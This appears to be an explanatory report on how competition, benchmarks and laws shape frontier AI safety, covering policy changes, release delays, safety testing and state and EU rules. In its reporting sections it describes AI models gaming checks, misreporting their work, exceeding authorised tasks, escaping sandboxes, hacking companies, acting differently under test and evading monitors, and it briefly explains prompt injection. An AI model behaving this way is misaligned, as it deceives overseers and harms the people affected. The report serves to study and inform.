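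Anthropic has changed its policy the most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. These pledges were less binding than they sounded, because Anthropic could revise the policy and had said it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

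Anthropic revised some details of its safety commitments shortly before they would have applied. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people against whom it had to protect its most dangerous models. It said that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees would be able to steal one. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company had also dropped a 2023 promise to define the next level of safeguards, including the tests that would trigger them, before it trained a model like Opus 4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Either explanation may be sound, but outsiders can't rely much on a promise that a company can rewrite a week before a launch.

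The largest change came on February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the current text (2026), Anthropic says of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this hasn't happened yet.

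An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in response to competitors. The first two commitments cover "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the speed of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay until there is a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
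| Every close competitor has shown that its safety measures are strong | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards, or nobody knows how strong they are | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from what the appendix leaves out. Anthropic has promised least for a close race against a careless rival, the situation in which economists would most expect safety to suffer. Anthropic does say in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. It also acknowledges that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell which situation it is in.

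Competition was part of the reason for the change. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also cited tests that often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and strict security measures that might be impossible without help from governments.

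Anthropic also reported that its old policy had partly worked. The policy pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic says it could do without other companies doing the same. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, which is evidence that one company's example can raise standards elsewhere. The new policy drops Anthropic's promise to stop development, but it requires the company to disclose more by publishing regular reports on the risks of its models, in some cases with a review by outside experts.

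### Models that developers held back

Developers have also delayed or restricted models when nobody forced them to. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which could use the model's unusual hacking skills to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Dario Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

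If that is right, Anthropic gave up some of its first-mover advantage to protect people who weren't its customers. A hacking tool threatens anyone with a computer, so this case is a better test than a fault that annoys the buyer. But only Anthropic knows how large its lead was. The limited release also brought the company attention and a valuable service to offer large organisations, so it may have lost less overall than giving up that lead would suggest.

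In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had made the model more persistent with difficult tasks, and according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

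The decision shows that a safety evaluation can stop a release by a company in a close race. It is weaker evidence that an evaluation would stop a release to prevent harm to outsiders, because customers would have noticed these faults. A business won't keep paying for an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work. Earlier the same month, OpenAI had said that GPT-6 Astra, a model it did release, had reached the "critical" level for hacking ability. OpenAI may have had adequate safeguards for that danger, but the two decisions fit a pattern of markets punishing visible faults more than hidden ones. The gap in OpenAI's release schedule was also short, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

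OpenAI has also interrupted its training. On September 20, a model that was supposed to have no internet access reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluations and tool use by its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions. Gioino counts this as its second such pause in three months. Both pauses followed an accident, so they show that OpenAI reacts to embarrassing failures but reveal less about what it does before one happens.

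### Six weeks, or two to three days

Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026 that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks would give it time to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

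The AI Futures Project's model implies that the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is so low because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. Its staff can keep looking for better training methods and use them when the run begins, so the new model may learn faster despite starting later. The estimate implies that Anthropic makes up about 39 or 40 of the 42 days.

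This also affects how much credit the delay deserves. If research continues almost as fast as before, Anthropic loses less of its technical lead than six weeks suggests. It may still lose sales, because it can't sell the model during those weeks. That matters because more than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The delay may be valuable even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only days, because Anthropic can use the time to learn how to protect the model from theft.

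Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. This could matter more than the six-week delay, which happens once, because a wait that applies to every new model can add up. Lifland reports that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four.

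Outsiders can't confirm any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when training begins. Only Anthropic decides when the security work is good enough. But the company had already mentioned a training delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), the prospectus also warned that such pauses could reduce revenue and help competitors. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so the delay is probably genuine. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

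### "No individual actor is willing to stop"

Developers say they can slow down only together. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. It now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. In a comment published with the letter, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

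The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a later slowdown would need, but it doesn't call for a slowdown now. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this modest request is one reason why so many people could sign. It also meant that nobody had to give anything up by signing. By contrast, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September before his stock options vested, according to Kim in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His sacrifice makes his sincerity easier to believe, but he was condemning the race as a whole, not reporting that someone had skipped a particular test.

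Amodei called for a slowdown a few days later in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Google DeepMind endorsed it within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. President Trump rejected the idea. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Anthropic committed to only one thing regardless of what others did: letting independent evaluators work inside the company and publish their findings. Everything that would slow the company down depended on competitors or governments. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model.

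Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models was "inherent to remaining at the frontier", according to Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. It described the returns on its safety spending as unclear, but said it believed the market would reward reliable and trustworthy AI. Both statements could be true, since a company can expect a reward without knowing how large it will be.

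Developers' own records show that they overstate the case when they say they can't slow down alone, a claim that benefits them because it excuses them from trying. Anthropic held back Mythos for four months and OpenAI cancelled a release, and both remained among the leaders. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that a company can delay by weeks or a few months on its own and stay competitive, but probably not by a year or more. Amodei told readers in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, but no developer has delayed for close to that long on its own.

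### Why rivals can't simply agree

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. AI companies compete partly by improving their models, so an agreement to improve them more slowly could be illegal even if its purpose was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous.

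Amodei therefore wants the government to give AI companies a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. On September 18, 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. To win, the subscribers would have to prove that the companies had an agreement, and executives expressing the same opinion in public is not enough by itself. Anthropic's release of a new model four days later also makes an agreement to slow down look unlikely. But even a weak lawsuit is expensive, and it gives company lawyers a reason to keep their executives from meeting.

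The courts have good reason to be suspicious, because competitors could use safety as an excuse to spend less on research while keeping their prices high. In 1969 the American government accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control devices. The carmakers settled the case without admitting guilt. An agreement among AI companies could slow safety work as easily as speed it up.

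Antitrust law allows each company, acting alone, to lengthen its tests, publish its results and invite outside evaluators. Altman has said that safety work needn't wait for an antitrust waiver. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may do. Such guidance would help most with sharing test results and security warnings. An agreement to release models more slowly would be much harder to defend.

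### Leaks and announcements

The public learns about rushed tests only when an employee talks to a journalist or a lawyer obtains the records, because no company announces that it tested a model too briefly. Companies can announce a voluntary delay themselves, at a time that suits them. Anthropic, for example, described its six-week delay eleven days after its shares began trading. Some cases of both kinds never become public, such as a hurried test at a company with loyal staff or an extra two weeks of testing that nobody thought worth mentioning.

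Counting the known cases therefore can't show whether rushed tests or delayed releases are more common. Suppose developers release 40 models, of which they rush the tests on 10, delay 10 and test 20 as planned. If employees reveal 20% of the rushed tests and companies announce 80% of the delays, the public hears of two rushed tests and eight delays. If those percentages are reversed, the public hears of eight rushed tests and two delays, even though the developers have behaved the same way.

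More leaks about testing have come from OpenAI than from its rivals, but it is also a large and famous company with many former employees who disagree with its leaders. Silence about another developer may mean that it tests carefully, or only that its staff don't talk. Google disclosed in September 2026 that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May. The disclosure came after the Wall Street Journal asked about the hacks, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

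This problem affects the safety frameworks less, because anyone can compare the old and new versions and see where a company has tightened or loosened its rules. That makes them the strongest evidence that competition has affected safety policy, and both OpenAI and Anthropic say in their own words that it has. The frameworks don't show that either company has skipped a test because of a rival. There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI allowed less time for testing in 2024 and 2025 than it had for GPT-4, but the evidence that competition was the cause comes mostly from anonymous insiders and the Raines' lawsuit.

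Evaluators working inside the companies could supply the missing dates, because they would see when a model was ready and how long testers had to examine it, even for releases that nobody leaks or announces. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let such evaluators in. But Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has yet given them full employee-level access, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

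## Studies of how well AI safety can be measured

Even a long safety test is of little use if it can't distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. Buyers and insurers can't reward the safer model unless a test can identify it, and regulators can't enforce a limit on a risk that nobody can measure.

In some older markets, measurement is good enough for prices to change behaviour. Moreira Tomei and colleagues describe how insurers raised premiums for commercial buildings in places prone to natural disasters, and owners responded by fitting new roofs and making other improvements. Insurers have decades of storm records and can inspect roofs, but they have nothing comparable for AI.

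### How often agents cheat

Independent testers can already compare models on some kinds of bad behaviour. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks for comparing models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent passes a check without doing the task. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests.

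OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. At the high end, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

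A gap that wide is useful to a business that wants an agent to work unsupervised. The low scores are harder to interpret. An average of 0.8% could mean that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats 0.8% of the time in every scenario, or 20% of the time in one and never in the other 24. A buyer whose work resembles that one scenario would see far more cheating than the average suggests. Even at 0.8%, an agent that has 500 chances to cheat in a day would cheat about four times. The average also doesn't measure how much damage the cheating would do.

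A second test, CheatBench from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, puts the chance of cheating at 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Claude cheats far less than Grok on both tests, so buyers can be fairly confident about that comparison. But the rate for Opus 5.5 is almost three times as high on CheatBench as on Gray Swan's test, because a model's cheating rate varies with how tempting the tasks are.

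Which model is safest also depends on the danger. Gray Swan tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the AI reads, such as a web page. Google did best. Attackers compromised its Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for a model from Nvidia. Even a 2.3% rate may not be low enough to protect a business from a persistent attacker. If every attack had the same independent chance of working, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would get through about 79% of the time. Real attacks resemble each other, so the true figure could be much lower, but a test with 15 attacks can't determine it.

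### How often models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact, using a method described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The firm asks the model difficult questions from 42 subjects, including law, medicine and engineering, and tells it that it is better not to answer than to be wrong. The model's hallucination rate is *I / (P + I + A)*, where *I* is the number of wrong answers, *P* the number of partly right answers, and *A* the number of questions it declines to answer.

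GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59% in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The formula leaves out every question the model got right, so this doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are false. To find how often a model is wrong overall, a buyer also needs the share of questions it gets right. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives enough information to calculate this for three models.

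| Model | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 65% | 50% | About 17% |

(The percentages of right and wrong answers for Opus 5.5 follow from its hallucination rate and its overall score of 48, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.)

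On 100 questions, Opus 5.5 would give about 17 more right answers than Argon and about 15 more wrong ones. Argon is therefore the better choice for a buyer if a wrong answer does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A hospital would probably choose Argon, while someone brainstorming quiz questions might prefer Opus 5.5.

These scores don't predict how often an assistant will be wrong in daily use. The questions are deliberately hard, and the models can't search the web, though most assistants can. A model can also get a low rate by refusing to answer, and one that refused every question would have a rate of 0%. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in some hallucination tests OpenAI ran in 2025.

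### What 1,000 clean trials prove

Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 independent tasks and it fails none. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is *(1 − p)^1000*. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003, so the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the model fails less than about 3 times in 1,000. A model that handles a million tasks a day could still fail almost 3,000 of them.

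After *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly *3/n*, so ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about 3 million such trials. At $1 a trial that would cost $3 million, which a frontier developer can afford, but a realistic test of an agent that works for hours costs far more than $1.

Short tests also let unsafe products pass. A model that fails once in 100,000 tasks has a 99% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. If those failures are serious, this test is very weak, because in the earlier label example care was more profitable than carelessness only if fewer than about 29% of unsafe products passed.

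The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running the same 25 scenarios 40 times each gives 1,000 results but covers only 25 kinds of task. If a tester picked 25 kinds of task at random and the model never cheated in any of them, it could still cheat in as much as 11% of all kinds of task.

Evaluators can't directly measure how often a rare disaster would happen. In the eight-week example, testing lowers the chance of a disaster from 5% to 2%. Confirming those numbers directly would require releasing the model hundreds of times and counting the disasters. Evaluators instead estimate the chance of each step that could lead to a disaster, for example that a criminal group tries to build a weapon, that the model gives it real help, and that the police don't stop it. If each of these three estimates could be off by a factor of three, their product could be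 off by a factor of 27. Testing the model mainly improves the second estimate.

Such tests can still change what a developer does. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies could decide to add safeguards without knowing the probability of an attack, but an insurer would need at least a rough estimate of it to set a premium.

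### Scores that depend on the setup

A model's score can change a lot when only the surrounding software changes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, with software adapted to it. With the benchmark's standard software it scored 62.7%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Safety evaluations that test for dangerous abilities have the same problem. A tester who uses a weaker setup may conclude that a model can't do something that a determined criminal could get it to do.

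*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* describes four scenarios in which the amount of cheating was highly sensitive to small changes in the prompt's wording. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control. A business might therefore see more or less cheating than the published scores suggest, depending on how carefully it writes its prompts.

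Testers also have to recognise cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI monitor to read the full record of a model's reasoning and actions. It treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Missed cases can also distort rankings. Suppose two models each cheat in 5% of runs, and a monitor catches 80% of one model's cheating but only 40% of the other's. Their measured cheating rates would be 4% and 2%, so the model that hides its cheating better would appear to cheat half as often.

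Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes good results weaker evidence about how they will behave after release.

Users' experience with a product can also differ from its test scores. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker, but Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, calls it "pretty misaligned" and finds it very good at producing what an AI grader would reward, even when the user wanted something else. Mowshowitz relies on users' impressions, which are less systematic than a benchmark but cover many more kinds of task than 25 scenarios can.

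### What government testers know

Some governments have built teams that can do this work themselves. In 2023, Britain started the body that became AISI with £100 million. It had about 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff. The American equivalent, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, started with up to $10 million from Congress for 2024. That year, the European Commission planned a staff of more than 140 for its AI Office, including lawyers and policy specialists as well as engineers.

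The British and American teams can examine some models before their public release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute this early access, and the two governments jointly tested a new version of Claude before its release that autumn. Google also advertised its cooperation with the US government on pre-release testing when it announced Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Customers learn from such an announcement that officials looked at the model, but not what they found or how long they had.

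Government testers with good access can find things that customers who see only the finished work would miss. In a study of cybersecurity tests, AISI found cheating in every model it examined, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. It defined cheating as going outside the scope of the task or doing something the rules explicitly banned. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its own actions as acceptable exceptions.

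NIST, the government standards agency that houses the American centre, has run into the same problem and warns that evaluators increasingly have to look for loopholes in their own tasks. For instance, an agent asked to repair a program might find the fix that human programmers had already published, which would make it appear better at programming than it is. NIST staff checked each case of successful cheating by hand, but the agency still cautions that its counts aren't an absolute claim about how any model behaves.

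A lack of expertise is therefore no longer the main obstacle for the few governments that have such teams. The teams still depend largely on developers' cooperation to see a model before release, and like everyone else, they have little evidence about rare disasters. Countries without a team must rely on these teams' findings or on what developers publish.

### Safety claims that help sell a model

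A developer can make a model look safer without lying, for example by reporting its score on a safety benchmark that mostly measures general ability. A more capable model will usually do better on an ethics exam because it is better at exams. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues combined models' results on ordinary capability tests into a single score and checked how strongly it correlated with their scores on safety benchmarks. The correlation was strong for many of the benchmarks, so a developer could train a more capable model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, even if the added capability made the model more dangerous.

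How often a model guesses is a better measure in this respect. Jackson and colleagues found that more intelligent models didn't reliably hallucinate less, and this still seems to be true. GPT-6.2 Astra came second in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking in November but guessed far more often than Gemini 4 Argon, a much less capable model.

Developers can also choose which results to publish. If a developer runs 20 safety tests on which its model and a rival's are equally good, its model will score higher on about ten of them by chance, and it can publish only those ten. Gray Swan's tracker includes favorable results for several companies. OpenAI could truthfully advertise the lowest cheating rate, and Google could advertise the best resistance to prompt injection, though another of Google's models cheated in 62.8% of runs.

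OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much freedom a company has in choosing a comparison, although the claim was about performance and cost, not safety. OpenAI reported that Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost per task. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI ran Astra below its maximum effort setting and compared it with Fable at maximum, where Fable is most expensive. Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's 113, because the test's leaderboard had excluded nine that used a fallback model. These details are available to readers, but few customers will check them.

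A company that invites outsiders to look for faults in its models can still decide which faults count. In 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new weaknesses in two models that anyone could download. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, praises the company for involving the public but points out that the contest didn't emphasise familiar harms, such as emotional dependence on chatbots. OpenAI had a sensible reason to pay for discoveries it didn't already have, but a contest of this kind doesn't show whether the company has fixed the problems it already knew about.

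### What independent testing has changed

Independent tests make this kind of selection harder, because the tester chooses the questions and publishes the bad scores too. Artificial Analysis (2026) has also made it harder for developers to train their models on the questions, by basing 60% of its main index on tests whose questions or answers are private. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes, so they have to trust the tester.

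Testers can have their own interests. Gray Swan works in AI security, so it benefits if businesses worry about unsafe agents. It says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings. It has also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's model did worst on prompt injection, so the partnership doesn't seem to have biased that result in Nvidia's favor.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks and design biological weapons, while OpenAI found that Claude was more vulnerable than its own models to some tricks for getting around safeguards. A competitor has the skill and the motive to find faults, but it may design an unfair test. Anthropic admitted that its setup might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

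Some evidence suggests that developers respond to published scores. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% in November 2025, the same as the company's previous models, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. About a year later, the rates for Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon were 4% and 11%. Artificial Analysis changed some of the questions in between, but this is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Google may have been reacting to the bad publicity or to customers' separate complaints about false answers.

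The improvement also helped Google in the rankings. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains that avoiding hallucination counts for 5% of the overall index. Carbon's advantage over Claude Opus 5.5 on that measure was worth about two points, and Carbon took first place in October by one point, so it would have come second without its lower hallucination rate. Rankings like this could reward developers for safety if buyers pay attention to them and testers include the right measures.

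OpenAI's scores moved the other way, from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, yet the newer model rose five points in the same index. A developer can easily make up for a few points lost on guessing by improving at coding or science. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes the company's tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. For that to happen, buyers would have to look at the safety scores separately instead of relying on a single overall ranking.

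## Safety laws and the difficulty of enforcing them

If buyers ignore safety scores, a government can still require companies to do the safety work. A safety mandate is a legal duty to test, report or limit risk, backed by a penalty. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all adopted mandates for developers of the most capable AI models. The wording of a mandate matters because a company can obey a badly written rule without making anyone safer.

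### Three ways to write the same rule

A court would struggle to enforce a law that orders developers to "test the model adequately before release", since the developer in the eight-week example could test for one week and call it adequate. The legislature could make the duty more precise by prescribing a method or a result, or by requiring the developer to write its own plan and follow it.

A rule about methods might require developers to spend eight weeks running 12 specified tests before release. An inspector can easily check compliance, but the tests soon go out of date. A legislator writing the rule in 2023 would have thought of chatbots that explain how to make weapons, but probably not of agents that break into other companies' computers during a test. Suppose the tests are so outdated that they cut the chance of a disaster from 5% to only 4.5%, instead of to 2%. They would then prevent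 $50 million of expected harm at a cost of $160 million, so society would lose a net $110 million if the developer obeyed.

A rule about results might forbid releasing a model with more than a 2% chance of causing a disaster. The developer can then use whatever tests work best, but nobody can reliably measure a 2% chance of something that has never happened. Punishing developers after a disaster doesn't solve this problem. A developer whose model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster escapes punishment 95% of the time, and a disaster doesn't prove that the developer broke the rule. If half of all models carry a 5% risk and the other half a 2% risk, about 29% of disasters will come from models that were within the limit. Rules about results work better for harms that happen often enough to count. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives the example of how often a bank approves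 fraudulent transactions.

The third version, which lawyers call management-based regulation, is "Publish a plan for testing your models, and follow it." The developer knows its own models better than a legislature does and can update the plan as they change, and an inspector can check whether it did what it promised. But a company can comply by following a weak plan. A developer that promises eight weeks of testing and stops after six has broken the law, while a rival that promises "whatever testing our staff consider appropriate" can stop after one week without breaking it. Developers' lawyers therefore have a reason to keep the promises vague.

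### What the state laws ask for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires plans from AI developers. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers of these models face the heaviest duties if their revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how they decide whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, how they use outside testers and how they protect unreleased models from theft.

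The law doesn't set a minimum for any of these. A developer must describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before a release, but it decides what is adequate. It can rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore legally drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in its voluntary policy in February 2026.

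SB 53 is stricter about disclosure. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments before or at the release of a new frontier model, so a system card that came almost three months late, as GPT-4o's did, could now be illegal. SB 53 defines frontier models by computing power, so a developer can no longer decide for itself which models count, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. Large developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries are confidential, so customers and insurers can't use them to compare companies.

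The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that encourages one person's suicide doesn't meet this definition, and neither do the sexualised images that Grok made of strangers.

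New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would have regulated results by banning the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York then rewrote the Act to resemble California's law. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report that it now uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue and requires large developers to publish safety protocols. The Act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the National Law Review.

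Illinois has gone furthest on checking compliance. Its SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final law, also bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the findings.

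These audits should catch a developer that breaks its promises but are less likely to catch one that promised very little, because the auditor mainly checks compliance with the Act and the developer's own framework. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has some reason to be lenient.

### Europe's rules and the wait for standards

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The evaluations must reflect the "state of the art", so that the rule doesn't go out of date as methods change. But to punish a developer for poor testing, the European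 Commission would have to show what the state of the art was at the time, and experts often disagree about that.

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter write their own safety frameworks, so Europe also relies heavily on companies' plans. But unlike California, the Commission can evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale. It has had these powers since August 2026.

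Other parts of the Act depend on technical standards that weren't ready in time. The Commission asked European standards bodies to write standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for those uses by up to 16 months. Companies can hardly prove that they follow unfinished standards, but postponing the rules would also delay protection for the people they were meant to help.

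Hadfield and Clark have a different objection to leaving the details to standards bodies. They think elected governments, not industry experts, should decide how much danger to accept in exchange for a more useful product, because that is a political choice. SB 53 raises the same concern because it requires developers to explain how they use "industry-consensus best practices", which the developers help to create.

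### Fines that cost less than waiting

The developer in the eight-week example loses $160 million by delaying its release. Most of the maximum fines are tiny by comparison.

| Law | Who checks | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine | Share of the $160 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | 15 days | $1 million per violation | 0.6% |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general and a new state office | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.6%, then 1.9% |
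| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditor and attorney general | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.6%, then 1.9% |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 19% if revenue is $1 billion, 938% if it is $50 billion |

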